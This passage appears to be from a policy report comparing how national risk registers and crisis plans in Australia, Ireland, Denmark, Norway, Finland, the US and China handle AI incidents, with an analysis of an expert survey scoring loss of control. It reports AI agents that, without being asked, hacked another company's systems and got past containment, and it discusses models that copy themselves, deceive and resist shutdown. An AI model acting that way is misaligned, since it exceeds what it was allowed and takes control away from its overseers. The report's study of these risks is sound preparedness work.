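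An AI incident could still come under the entry for cyber incidents, which the department defines as unwanted or unexpected events that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its data. This definition doesn't require a human attacker, so an incident like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, would fit if it were serious enough to need a national response. The Department of Home Affairs would then coordinate that response using an existing cyber plan.

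Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that works on large-scale risks, think this is a poor fit. Their Open Forum article *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* gives two examples. If an AI system coaches someone through making a biological weapon, nobody has breached a computer. If a model evades its operators and copies itself, the harm comes from the model's own actions, not from a compromised system. They fear that officials would call in the wrong people and follow the wrong plan.

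The first example is convincing. Health officials or the police could deal with the consequences, but cyber specialists would have no breach to investigate. The second is weaker, because a model that copies itself onto other people's servers has compromised those servers. Cyber specialists could investigate that breach, but they would also need help from people who understand the model, many of whom work for companies overseas.

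If no existing plan works, officials can turn to the entry for novel hazards. The minister for emergency management and NEMA then lead by default until the government agrees on someone more suitable. This is a sensible fallback that avoids an early dispute over who leads, but it has no national plan. The wording is also slightly awkward for AI, because a novel hazard is one that officials have "not anticipated", and the Australian government has been publicly discussing AI incidents since December 2025.

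The national audit office, ANAO, found that officials had added space weather to the list because it threatened critical infrastructure, and cyber incidents because a review of past crises had shown confusion about roles. Space weather is an encouraging precedent for anyone who wants AI on the list, because officials added it after identifying a risk, not after a failed response. The auditors also recommended that scenario planning be a regular part of revising the framework. They noted that NEMA's two national exercises each year had focused mainly on natural disasters, and asked the agency to consider other hazards too. The departments agreed.

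The framework comes up for review every year. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet describes the changes in the September 2025 version as "minor administrative updates".

### The infrastructure review and the climate assessment

The *Critical Infrastructure Annual Risk Review* looks more like the British register. The Critical Infrastructure Security Centre, part of the Department of Home Affairs, published the third edition in November 2025. Its analysts sort risks into five groups: cyber and information, supply chains, physical security, natural hazards and personnel. They then plot each risk by its plausibility and the worst damage it could do. These judgements are qualitative, so they show which risks are more plausible than others but not how likely each one is. The review covers only risks to infrastructure such as power, water and hospitals.

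An "extreme-impact cyber incident" ranks first for damage and fourth for plausibility. AI is not in the top five on either list. The centre discusses AI in the introduction as a technology whose benefits will depend on dealing with the new threats it brings. As with the British scores, AI may have influenced the ranking of the cyber risks, but the lists do not show by how much.

The Critical Infrastructure Security Centre has often described AI as a tool for attackers. Its *Artificial intelligence factsheet* explains how criminals can use AI for phishing, and Capital Brief's *AI-driven malware poses rising threat to Australia's critical infrastructure* reported that the second edition of the Critical Infrastructure Annual Risk Review warned of hackers using AI to write malware and deceive people. *Critical Infrastructure Annual Risk Review highlights changing risk landscape* (2025), the Department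 of Home Affairs' announcement of the third edition, instead highlighted "new and more complex risks" from agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and act with little supervision. That phrase could refer to an agent that a hacker hijacks, one that makes mistakes, or one that pursues the wrong goal.

The definitions of the five groups, which come from the legal rules on how infrastructure companies must manage risk, are a bigger obstacle. Cyber hazards include cases where "a person" misuses a computer system or takes control of an asset without authority. Personnel hazards include a critical worker acting through malice or negligence. An AI agent that damages a power station while carrying out an innocent instruction is neither a person nor a worker. The definitions say what each group "includes" and are not exhaustive, so a company could still plan for such a case, but one that only works through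 the examples could easily miss it.

The Australian Climate Service's *Australia's National Climate Risk Assessment Report 2025* (2025) instead examines one long-term danger in depth. According to Energy Matters' *Australia's First National Climate Risk Assessment*, it identifies 63 nationally significant risks across eight systems and selects 11 of them for closer analysis. It also warns that by 2050 over 1.5 million people could live in coastal areas with a high risk of flooding. The government published a climate adaptation plan at the same time, as Energy Magazine's *Federal Government releases first National Climate Risk Assessment* reported.

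A similar assessment of AI would improve greatly on the four pages in Britain's *Chronic Risks Analysis*. It could follow the effects of AI through the health system, the economy and infrastructure, and attach dates to its projections. Those projections would be much less reliable than climate projections, because climate scientists have long records and tested models, and nobody has either for advanced AI. Detailed assessments can also be slow to reach the public. The Senate's terms of reference asked the Senate Environment and Communications References Committee (2025) to investigate the government's "secrecy and withholding" of the climate assessment since 2024, though that wording was not a finding.

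| | AI entry | Event or trend | Score | Systems acting against human intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Risk Profile | None | Natural hazards only | Ratings by local area, none for AI | Outside its scope |
| Crisis framework | None | Events | None for any hazard | Not mentioned in the list, but the "novel" entry could apply |
| Infrastructure review | None among the top-ranked risks | AI appears as a technological trend | Qualitative, with AI in neither top five | Not in the hazard definitions |
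| Climate assessment | None | Trend, with effects on events | Priority climate risks only | Outside its scope |

### Plans and speeches about AI

The government made its most direct commitment on AI emergencies in the National AI Plan of December 2025. Grundy and Sadler report in Open Forum that the government said it was preparing for "any potential AI-related incident" and evaluating how harms from AI fit within the crisis framework. It intends to use the existing arrangements, so it will probably decide which entry an AI incident belongs under.

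Grundy and Sadler want a separate category and a dedicated plan, and they point out that China's national emergency plan already lists AI security. Their proposal is mostly about practical preparation. In a crisis, the government can bring together federal and state officials and private companies through the National Coordination Mechanism, which met 19 times in 2025, according to NEMA's *2025 in review* (2025). Few AI developers or data centre operators have dealt with the mechanism. Officials would need to know in advance who could restrict access to a model, roll back a service or cut off its computing power, and how that would affect hospitals or banks that depended on it. They would also need contacts in the United States, because a model causing harm in Australia might be running there.

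These suggestions would be useful even if the government kept AI under the cyber entry, because a cyber plan could include the same contacts and powers. The case for a separate category rests on incidents that involve no breach, and on the risk that cyber officials would be slow to hand over an incident outside their responsibility.

In 2026 the government spoke more plainly about misalignment. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, told a forum at the University of Sydney in July that powerful models were "already doing things their creators never intended: cheating, deceiving, going their own way" (quoted in Weatherall, 2026, *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*). His statement about systems acting against human intent is clearer than anything in the British entry on AI.

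Charlton also described the work of Australia's new AI Safety Institute. It tests new models, helps regulators and other agencies respond to emerging risks, and works on how companies and governments should develop and govern AI. Weatherall, a law professor, reports that the institute is working with CSIRO, the national science agency, on alignment, and is also studying what can go wrong when AI agents interact without supervision. A week later, GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026) reported that the institute had begun testing frontier systems and finished the project on interacting agents.

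The same announcement listed five priorities for the whole government: a legal duty of care for AI companies, privacy, safety at work, consumer protection, and rules for automated decisions in federal agencies. The list did not include a plan for AI incidents, although the government said it was not exhaustive.

Security agencies have meanwhile concentrated on cyberattacks, and two of their publications treat AI as a risk driver. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a joint statement by the Five Eyes cyber security agencies of Australia and its four closest intelligence partners, warned in June that AI would transform both attack and defence within months. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* tells Australian government bodies that frontier AI makes known software flaws and old systems more dangerous, creating a "vulnerability storm".

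None of these statements can replace an entry in a risk assessment. Charlton described behaviour that researchers have already seen, mostly in tests. To turn this into an entry, officials would need to write a scenario, score it and assign a lead department. An entry also usually stays until someone decides to remove it, while officials may stop using a speech when the minister changes jobs. The AI Safety Institute's tests could supply some of the evidence if there were an assessment to send it to.

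### The effects of having no public list

The Australian government may have a secret all-hazards assessment. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet says the federal government carries out and coordinates threat and security risk assessments. Some of these are presumably classified, and if one covers loss of control over AI, the businesses that run power stations and hospitals might never hear of it.

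Because Australia has no public list of the risks it assesses, nobody outside government can show that officials have left AI out. If a senator asks why AI has no entry in the crisis framework, a minister can fairly reply that the novel hazard entry covers it. The senator still wouldn't learn whether officials think the danger is likely or serious. In Britain, Dan Jarvis's answer about loss of control at least confirmed that the government classified AI as a chronic risk.

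There is also no official way to compare AI with other dangers. Weatherall reports that the AI Safety Institute has A$29.4 million over four years, which is about A$7 million a year. The Disaster Ready Fund, which pays for projects that protect communities from natural hazards, had up to A$200 million for 2025–26, according to NEMA's *Corporate Plan 2025–26 to 2028–29* (2025). The government has published no estimates of likelihood and harm that would let Parliament judge whether this difference is reasonable. It may be, since flood defences cost more than research staff and floods happen every year.

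An article in The Strategist addressed this with a survey of experts, using British scores as the benchmark. This was a reasonable substitute, but the British scores reflect British conditions, so a comparison between AI and a wildfire in England is not much help to a planner in New South Wales.

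## AI in the assessments of other governments

The Irish government lists AI as a separate strategic risk, while the Danish government describes it as a tool that hackers misuse. Norway and Finland planned new national assessments for 2026, so their older documents are a poor guide to officials' current views. China reportedly names AI in its national emergency plan.

### Ireland's two assessments

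The Irish government publishes two documents called the National Risk Assessment. The Department of the Taoiseach (the prime minister) writes one on strategic risks, and the Department of Defence leads the other, on national emergencies. This division resembles the British one between chronic and acute risks, except that the Irish strategic list also includes some sudden dangers, such as pandemics and terrorism.

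Ireland's *National Risk Assessment 2024* lists 24 strategic risks in five groups. "Artificial Intelligence and other advanced technologies" is one of five technological risks, alongside energy security, digital exclusion, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Because cybersecurity has a separate entry, officials can discuss effects of AI unrelated to hacking.

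The Department of the Taoiseach's *National Risk Assessment 2023* (2024) already listed disruptive technology among its 25 risks. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI poses significant threat to Irish jobs, says report*, that edition warned that AI threatened jobs and could produce disinformation, deepfakes and conspiracy theories, which might distort markets or cause political instability. These are harms from misuse and economic change. The 2024 title is broad enough to include loss of control as well, but an emergency planner can't tell from the title alone which of these dangers to prepare for.

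Ireland's process for choosing strategic risks probably makes it easier to add a subject like AI. According to the OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks*, the Irish government introduced the process after the 2008 financial crisis to prevent groupthink. A steering group from all the departments drafts a list and reviews the literature, and the government then asks the public whether anything is missing. The consultation for the 2024 edition lasted nearly four weeks. Someone who proposes a new risk for Britain's register needs evidence that it passes a minimum likelihood, whereas in Ireland it may be enough to persuade the steering group that the risk is significant.

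Ireland's list groups risks by theme without scoring them, so readers cannot tell whether the government worries more about AI or about housing. The Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, has described it as an opportunity to discuss strategic risks, and said it does not replace the detailed preparations of departments and agencies.

The list is also old. According to The Irish Times' *Government has not published risk assessment since 2024 despite rising global tensions* (2026), the government published no edition in 2025, the first gap since 2014 apart from disruption during the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2026, Martin said that the September 2024 edition "remains valid today" and that his department aimed to produce another later in the year. The government had given a similar answer in 2025. Eighteen months without an update matters much more for an entry on AI than for one on demographic change.

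#### The assessment with scores

The Irish Department of Defence's assessment is closer to the British register. The Government of Ireland's *Tánaiste publishes results of National Risk Assessment 2023* describes 22 civil, natural, transport and technological risks that could cause a national emergency. Departments and agencies submit the risks they consider serious enough to include. After training, groups of experts place each risk on a matrix of likelihood and impact. The process repeats every three years, and in March 2024 the government published the latest edition that the OECD examined.

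According to the OECD, the four most important risks in that edition were a pandemic, a cyberattack, an infection resistant to antimicrobial drugs, and disruption to a critical supply chain. British officials removed antimicrobial resistance from their scored register because they considered it chronic. The Irish risk's title refers to an infection, which is easier to treat as an event than the gradual spread of resistance. Officials could similarly score one kind of AI incident instead of the whole technology.

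The Irish method allows officials to leave a new risk unscored. They keep a separate group of emerging risks that have not reached "a level of maturity" at which experts can analyse them with the normal method. Departments are supposed to watch for early signs and then recommend moving a risk into the full assessment, keeping it in the emerging group, or removing it.

One of two weaknesses the OECD found in this arrangement is that each group of experts looked for emerging risks within its own specialism, so they could all miss a risk that spans several. Loss of control could fall between the Irish groups, as it could between the Dutch themes.

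The Irish assessment's other weakness is that it defines emerging risks as those that experts cannot yet fully assess but expect to appear in the medium or long term. The OECD objects that this confuses emerging risks with delayed ones. Experts may not be able to estimate an event's likelihood, but that does not mean it will happen later. An unprecedented AI incident could be hard to score and still happen next year.

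Departments also differ in how well they look for early signs of risk. One public servant told the OECD that not all departments and agencies had established the practice. The OECD also saw room for more exercises on emerging risks.

The *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, covers AI that public bodies use in real working environments, where it may make decisions or automate tasks. The centre plans to use the results to revise its security guidance. That should help an agency choose a chatbot or an AI agent, but it is not meant to help with an emergency caused by a system that someone else operates.

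### Denmark: AI as a tool for hackers

*Nationalt Risikobillede 2025* is the fourth edition of Denmark's national risk assessment. Styrelsen for Samfundssikkerhed, the agency responsible for civil preparedness and cybersecurity, published it on 10 April 2025, according to *Styrk kommunens beredskab*, a guide from KL, the association of Danish municipalities. The assessment covers about the next five years and is mainly for officials and companies that provide essential services.

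The agency describes 16 types of incident, including cyber incidents, energy shortages, drought, terrorism and events in space. None is specifically about AI. Two further chapters, on international security and climate change, cover what the agency calls a "backdrop" (*bagtæppe*) to the others. The security chapter includes sabotage, broken supply chains and migration. The agency calls climate change a *risikoforstærker*, or risk amplifier, because it makes several kinds of incident more frequent or more harmful.

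This backdrop is a formal place for risk drivers. It has no chapter on AI either, though AI could fit there because it can affect cyberattacks, disinformation, terrorism and accidents. In the summary, the agency mentions AI only in the paragraph on cyber incidents, as one of three developments it expects to affect the risk, along with the outsourcing of computer systems and quantum computers.

In a short passage on AI in the cyber chapter, the agency writes that hackers can already misuse AI to produce convincing phishing emails and parts of malicious programs, and to research possible victims. It concludes that this could make a successful attack more likely. The passage is about misuse, because in each example a person chooses the target and uses AI to help.

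The rest of the chapter focuses less on attackers. The agency warns that many authorities and companies depend on a few large computing suppliers, and that an attack or a technical fault at one of them could affect all its customers. It also considers faults and attacks in the industrial systems that control electricity, heat and water. An AI agent that damaged one of these systems by mistake would therefore fit the chapter, although the passage on AI does not mention this possibility.

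#### An older judgement about autonomy

Danish officials have addressed autonomous attacks more directly in a specialised assessment. CFCS, the national cyber security centre that became part of the agency in January 2025, wrote that generative AI cannot plan and carry out attacks "på egen hånd" (on its own). It explained that the technology typically produces output from a user's written or spoken instructions, and that hackers can then use this output in an attack. The second edition of an English version, *Hackers exploit generative AI*, was published in July 2024.

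This was a reasonable description of a chatbot, but it does not fit the AI agents of 2026. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they planned and carried out the attack themselves, and nobody had asked them to. An assessment that starts from what a user wants cannot explain that attack.

CFCS already rated the threats from cyber espionage and cybercrime as "MEGET HØJ" (very high), because states and some criminals had the skills and resources to do without AI. Very high is the top level of the Danish scale, so the rating could not rise if AI made these threats worse. Any government that treats AI as a risk driver could face the same problem with threats it already rates at the top of its scale.

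#### How the Danish method treats new dangers

The Danish method is more flexible than the British one. For each type of incident, Styrelsen for Samfundssikkerhed considers a realistic worst case and rates four features that make it difficult to manage: how long it lasts, how far it spreads, how often it happens and how little warning there is. It then rates the harm to life, health, the environment, the economy, property and essential services. The ratings are mostly qualitative, with no fixed thresholds, and show how the types of incident compare with each other.

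Frequency is only one of ten ratings, so officials could compare an AI incident with a storm without claiming to know exactly how likely the incident is. A planner would learn, for instance, that the incident might spread further than a storm and come with less warning. But relative ratings do not show whether either danger is likely enough to justify spending much money on it.

The agency has also changed its categories when the dangers changed. Earlier editions treated an energy shortage as a consequence of other incidents, such as storms. The 2025 edition gives energy shortages a separate chapter because they can also begin inside the energy sector. A similar argument applies to AI. Officials can cover AI-assisted hacking under cyberattacks, but if an AI system can start an incident without a hacker, it is a source of risk as well as a tool.

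Another change in 2025 makes that easier. The agency renamed nuclear and maritime accidents "incidents" to reflect the growing danger of sabotage. The new names cover damage from both mistakes and deliberate acts, so officials could tell which chapter applied to a shipwreck caused by a misaligned AI system without first deciding whether the system had "meant" to cause it.

Each chapter also has a fictional "what if" scenario, which organisations can adapt for their own exercises. In the cyber scenario, a ransomware attack hits several Danish pharmaceutical companies at once and locks thousands of computers. Most companies restore much of their data and resume work after two weeks. But investigators suspect that hackers had been inside the systems for years, and some patients lose trust in the companies' medicines and refuse to take them.

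The Danish scenario does not involve AI, but a suspected long, hidden intrusion would also be a central problem after a loss of control over an AI system. Engineers would have to work out what the system had changed before anyone noticed it, and whether a backup was safe to use. A hospital that practised the scenario would gain useful experience, but not in dealing with an AI system that was active and adapting to the response.

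### Norway and Finland between editions

Norway's civil protection directorate, DSB, has moved from a single collection of scenarios, *Analyser av krisescenarioer 2019* (2019), to several kinds of analysis. In its *Årsrapport 2025*, DSB warns readers to use the 2019 collection with caution because some of its analyses contain outdated and incomplete information. DSB has put short versions of 13 scenario analyses on its website and planned to finish a new national risk assessment in autumn 2026. The new assessment is meant to identify events that could have extensive consequences across sectors and regions.

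Officials can give much more detail when they study one technical danger at a time, as a Norwegian analysis shows. DSB's *Risikoanalyse av manipulering av satellittbaserte tidssignaler* (2026) examines a scenario in which a foreign state secretly falsifies the time signals that Norwegian systems receive from satellites. Power grids, banks and telephone networks need clocks that agree to within tiny fractions of a second. If the clocks disagree, data stops moving between systems and services begin to fail.

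DSB explains the technology and how an attacker could interfere with it, then describes a scenario that lasts several weeks and estimates how likely it is. It follows the effects through six services: electricity, digital infrastructure, finance, aviation, railways and roads. It identifies seven things that affect how vulnerable each service is, such as dependence on GPS and the lack of a backup time source. Finally, it assesses the effects on life and health, the economy, social stability and democratic government, and suggests what organisations and the authorities could do.

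The results differ a lot between services. DSB considers the railways less vulnerable now, because much of the equipment that controls trains is mechanical, but expects them to become more dependent on accurate time when a new digital signalling system arrives. Norway's central bank has a secure source of time with backups. Another bank whose clock differed by a few microseconds could not trade or settle payments.

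This would be a good model for a scenario about AI. Like accurate time, AI is a shared component that many services might depend on, and organisations may not know where it comes from. DSB notes that companies often get their time through a cloud service without knowing its original source, which makes errors hard to trace. A hospital could similarly buy software without knowing which AI model it uses. An analysis like DSB's would show which services would fail if that model misbehaved or had to be switched off, and which had a backup.

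DSB could list real cases of falsified satellite signals, but officials assessing a loss of control over AI have far fewer incidents to learn from. The satellite scenario also involves a deliberate act by a hostile state. DSB says the consequences would include people's fear of losing "national control" over essential functions, meaning control by the Norwegian authorities rather than human control over machines.

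Norwegian exercises may still help with some of the consequences of an AI incident. In November 2025, more than 60 public and private organisations took part in an exercise about a hybrid attack that cut off electricity and telecommunications. They practised communicating by other means and building a reliable picture of events amid false news. They would need the same skills if an AI system caused the failures, but someone would also have to find and stop the system.

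Finland's latest available assessment, the Ministry of the Interior's *National risk assessment 2023* (2023), is older than Denmark's. It came out in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT. Its purpose is to anticipate "relatively sudden incidents" that require unusual action from the authorities, or even help from other countries. This scope resembles the British definition of an acute risk and would fit a sudden loss of control much better than a gradual one. Finland's Security Committee, which coordinates preparedness across government, expected the next assessment in 2026.

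Finland's Security Committee has a broader idea of where threats come from than the Dutch intelligence services had in 2024. Its *Threats targeting the vital functions of society* says that the sources may include "human actions, technological advancements, or natural events". Listing technology separately from human actions leaves room for harm that nobody intends, but the wording is too general to show that the committee had AI in mind. Finnish cyber officials have recently emphasised misuse. In June 2026, the transport and communications agency Traficom (2026) named the use of AI in attacks as one of its key concerns.

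| Assessment | Latest edition described here | What it covers | How officials assess the risks | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, strategic | September 2024 | 24 short-, medium- and long-term risks | Literature review and consultation | Next edition planned for 2026 |
| Ireland, emergencies | March 2024 | 22 risks that could cause a national emergency | Matrix of likelihood and impact | Three-year cycle |
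| Denmark | April 2025 | 16 types of incident over about five years | Mostly qualitative comparison | Previous edition in 2022 |
| Norway | Separate analyses, including one from 2026 | Serious events that could affect several sectors | Detailed study of each scenario | New national assessment due in autumn 2026 |
| Finland | February 2023 | Relatively sudden incidents | Effects on vital functions of society | Next edition due in 2026 |

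### Assessments for Europe and the world

Some of the similarities between these countries come from European Union rules. The EU's civil protection mechanism, through which countries help each other in disasters, requires them to report on their main risks. Finland based its assessment on the decision that created the mechanism, and Ireland's Department of Defence follows European Commission guidance on it. Norway is not an EU member but takes part, and DSB plans to use its new assessment for the same reports. A system for sharing rescue teams and equipment encourages governments to concentrate on emergencies and gives them less reason to report a gradual loss of human control.

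In its 2025 preparedness strategy, the EU promised an assessment of risks and threats for the whole Union. Such an assessment would cover some AI incidents better than separate national reports. If the same model failed in hospitals in ten countries, each government might see only its own share of the damage and underestimate the total. All ten might also expect help from the same few specialists.

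In December 2022, the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which covers events that could seriously harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. It requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of these risks, including those from emerging technologies. The assessment must look 30 years ahead, compared with the five years British officials use for accidents.

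RAND's 2024 *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers six hazards: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, sudden and severe climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid or comet impacts. It concludes that AI could make some of the other hazards worse and could destabilise economies, governments and infrastructure. It also considers the possibility that people would lose the power to shape their own future, which is close to a gradual loss of control.

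The US assessment treats AI as both a risk driver and a hazard in its own right, so it covers more than the Danish passage on hackers. But its threshold, setting back civilisation, is too high for ordinary emergency planning. An AI system that disabled one country's hospitals for a week would cause a national disaster but fall far below that threshold.

Canadian officials have used scenarios to explore AI. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, worked with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister, on its *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026). Staff from the government's foresight organisation led two of the discussion groups at the project's workshop. The report presents its authors' opinions, so its scenarios, like the British *AI Scenarios 2030*, are not government policy.

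### China's emergency response plan

The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks as a potential national disaster. It also reports that national guidelines set severity levels for AI incidents and describe a four-phase response. The article calls China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis.

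A response plan has a different purpose from a risk assessment. An assessment of a river flood estimates how likely it is, how many people it might kill and how long the electricity might be off. Officials use these estimates beforehand to decide how much to spend on defences and rescue teams. A response plan sets out who takes charge once the river rises, when they should ask for national help, and what each organisation must do.

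Officials use the severity levels in a response plan to grade an incident that is already happening, so these levels, unlike scores on a risk matrix, do not require an estimate of probability. The Chinese government can therefore prepare for an AI emergency without estimating how likely one is, the step that makes such an emergency so hard to add to the British register. It can decide who would respond to a rare event even if experts disagree about whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

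Australia's crisis framework is the closest comparison. Under it, an AI incident could fall under either the cyber entry or the one for novel hazards. If the Chinese plan names AI separately, Chinese officials have at least decided that AI incidents need their own entry, which could save time in the first hours of a crisis.

It is less clear which AI incidents the Chinese plan covers. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so "AI security" could refer to an attack on an AI system, an accident caused by one, or both. The article in The Strategist gives examples of a loss of control, including AI systems that manipulate financial markets or that copy themselves and resist shutdown. These are the article's own examples of a possible AI crisis, and Chinese officials may not have had the same cases in mind.

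Severity levels could also be difficult to apply to a loss of control of an AI system. After an earthquake, officials can count damaged buildings and injured people. In the first hours after the system escaped, there might be little visible damage, even if it had already copied itself to other computers. Officials would respond too weakly if they graded the incident only by the harm so far. They would also need to consider what the system could do next and whether anyone could still stop it.

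## Scoring loss of control on the registers' scales

The British government has never published a score for a loss of control over AI, and in 2024 the Dutch intelligence services said only that the chance was "very small". But both countries' scales are public, and in 2025 an Australian charity used the British method to survey experts about AI. The experts' answers allow a rough estimate of the score a loss of control would get, and of how much that score depends on the method.

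### The British and Dutch scales

The UK government's 2025 register and the 2022 Dutch analysis by the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid both use five classes for likelihood and five for impact. The figures below come from these two documents.

| Class (UK / Netherlands) | Likelihood, UK | Likelihood, Netherlands | Deaths, UK | Deaths, Netherlands | Cost, UK | Cost, Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
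| 1 / A | Below 0.2% | Below 0.05% | 1–8 | Below 10 | Millions of pounds | Below €50 million |
| 2 / B | 0.2–1% | 0.05–0.5% | 9–40 | 10–100 | Tens of millions | €50–500 million |
| 3 / C | 1–5% | 0.5–5% | 41–200 | 100–1,000 | Hundreds of millions | €500 million–5 billion |
| 4 / D | 5–25% | 5–50% | 201–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 | Billions | €5–50 billion |
| 5 / E | Above 25% | 50–100% | Above 1,000 | Above 10,000 | Tens of billions | Above €50 billion |

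British likelihoods cover five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for attacks, while Dutch likelihoods always cover five years. British likelihoods and deaths rise roughly fivefold with each step up the scale, while British costs and all the Dutch figures rise roughly tenfold. Steps this large let rare and common dangers fit on one chart, but they also make the classes so wide that the Dutch scale puts a danger with a 6% chance in the same class as one with a 45% chance.

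Assessors measure more than deaths and costs. British officials score seven kinds of harm from 0 to 5 and combine the scores into one number. Dutch experts use 18 criteria and consider society disrupted if the damage to at least one national interest reaches class C.

Two of the Dutch criteria, damage to the country's digital space and damage to democratic government, would suit an AI incident well. Experts score the second by how many parts of democratic government are damaged (such as political representation, public administration and the courts), how badly, and for how long. An AI system that gradually took decisions away from officials might score highly on this criterion even if it killed nobody.

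### How the Australian survey worked

The charity was Good Ancestors, which has also called for an Australian AI crisis plan. It published its *Australian AI Legislation Stress Test* in August 2025 and gave the main results in Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government on cybersecurity. Sixty-four experts in fields including AI, public policy, national security and law assessed five threats:

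- **Unreliable agent actions:** an AI agent pursues the right goal badly, for example by inventing the results of a security check.
- **Unauthorised agent actions:** an agent competently pursues a goal that its user did not intend, for example by breaking into databases when asked to do market research.
- **Open-weight misuse:** people download a published model and remove its safeguards.
- **Access to dangerous capabilities:** a model helps more people to make weapons or carry out cyberattacks.
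- **Loss of control:** an AI company loses control of a model that copies itself, improves itself or gets past the measures meant to contain it.

Good Ancestors asked how likely each threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, how severe the harm would be if it happened, and whether the government's current measures were adequate. "Moderate" harm began at nine deaths or A$20 million in economic costs, "significant" harm at 41 deaths or A$200 million, and "catastrophic" harm at just over 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion.

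| Threat | Gave at least a 55% chance of "moderate" or greater harm | Expected "significant" harm or worse | Expected "catastrophic" harm | Called current measures inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 71% | 48% | Not stated | 78% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 47% | 43% | 9% | 80% |
| Open-weight misuse | 52% | 67% | 17% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 42% | 84% |
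| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 54% | 93% |

Experts rated loss of control the least likely of the five threats and the most severe. According to The Strategist, they considered it 10 to 20% likely within five years. Their median severity rating was "catastrophic".

The range of 10 to 20% looks like one of the survey's answer categories, not a calculated margin of error. Two of the survey's other figures, 40 to 50% and 55% or more, match the terms "realistic probability" and "likely or probable" on the scale that British intelligence analysts use. If 10 to 20% was a category, the median expert chose it, but the experts disagreed, and about one in six thought harm was more likely than not.

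The answers on severity varied just as much. A quarter of the experts expected fewer than 41 deaths and less than A$200 million in costs, while just over half expected a catastrophe. If a handful of experts had answered differently, the median would have been one class lower. Some of the variation may be real disagreement, but some experts may have pictured a different event, such as a runaway program that engineers stop within days.

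The definitions also overlap. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents exceeded their authority and got past their containment, so the incident fits both the second threat and the fifth. In the study's press release, *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (Australians for AI Safety, 2025), Good Ancestors reported that every threat except loss of control was a "realistic probability" or "likely". A planner would therefore give such an incident a British likelihood score of 5 if they classed it as an unauthorised action, but 4 if they classed it as a loss of control.

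### Likelihood and severity for different events

A British department estimates the likelihood and impact of the same reasonable worst-case scenario. In its survey, Good Ancestors instead asked for the likelihood of at least moderate harm and, separately, for the severity. The 10 to 20% is therefore the chance of a loss of control that kills at least nine Australians or costs at least A$20 million, not the chance of one that kills more than 1,000.

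The likelihood of a catastrophic loss of control depends on how often a harmful one would become a catastrophe, which Good Ancestors did not ask. If half did, the chance of catastrophe would be 5 to 10% and the British score would be 4. If one in ten did, the chance would be 1 to 2% and the score 3. If one in a hundred did, the score would be 1.

This weakens the claim in The Strategist that loss of control is similar to a pandemic in both likelihood and consequence. The British register gives its catastrophic pandemic scenario a 5 to 25% chance. Loss of control would be that likely only if between a quarter and a half of the harmful events were catastrophic. That share could be right, but the survey provides no evidence for it.

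Some of the labels could also mislead a British reader. Nine to 40 deaths counts as "moderate" harm in the Australian survey but only as "limited" harm in the British register. The press release also gives severity in deaths per year, whereas the British method counts the total harm from one event. Deaths per year would be a natural measure for a chronic risk but is awkward for a single emergency.

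### The choice of experts

A more obvious objection is that an advocacy group, Good Ancestors, chose the panel. It campaigns for an Australian AI Act and helps to organise Australians for AI Safety. It released the study while the governing Labor Party was divided over how to regulate AI, and its *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026) still used the results to argue for new rules.

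The press release describes the experts as coming from "top universities, law firms and AI labs", but does not state how many people Good Ancestors invited or how many declined. The contributors it quotes include the head of AI safety at Arcadia Impact, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and an AI governance researcher at MIT FutureTech. People who already worry about AI are more likely to accept an invitation from a charity that shares their concern than people who consider the subject silly.

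This objection is serious, and the selection of experts probably raised the estimates. It applies most to the question about government measures, where 93% gave the answer that best suited the campaign. It applies less to the ranking of the threats, because experts who only wanted to raise the alarm about loss of control would be unlikely to have rated it the least likely of the five.

Estimates from other panels provide a rough check. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) in May and June 2026. They estimated the chance of an AI-driven event by the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert's estimate was 62% and the median superforecaster's was 70%, compared with 35% among the general public.

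Both groups of forecasters also put the chance of such an event by 2031 at one in four. That estimate seems to be conditional on one happening by 2050, which would make the overall chance by 2031 roughly 16 to 18%. This figure covers every kind of AI harm worldwide, so loss of control could account for only part of it. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

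By this standard, an estimated 10 to 20% chance of a loss of control that harms Australia looks somewhat high. The difference is smaller than it seems, because the Australian threshold for harm was much lower. The superforecasters, who had no obvious stake in Australian law, were also slightly more pessimistic than the AI experts.

A third panel was more worried than either. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which people answer, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. The experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The survey supports Good Ancestors less strongly than its size suggests, because the two panels may draw on the same circle of people. MIT FutureTech also produces the catalogue of AI risks behind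 the MIT project.

The Australian figure is good enough for testing how the scales work. A government that wants a score for planning should choose its own experts, include some sceptics, and ask each of them about the same scenario.

### Converting five years to two

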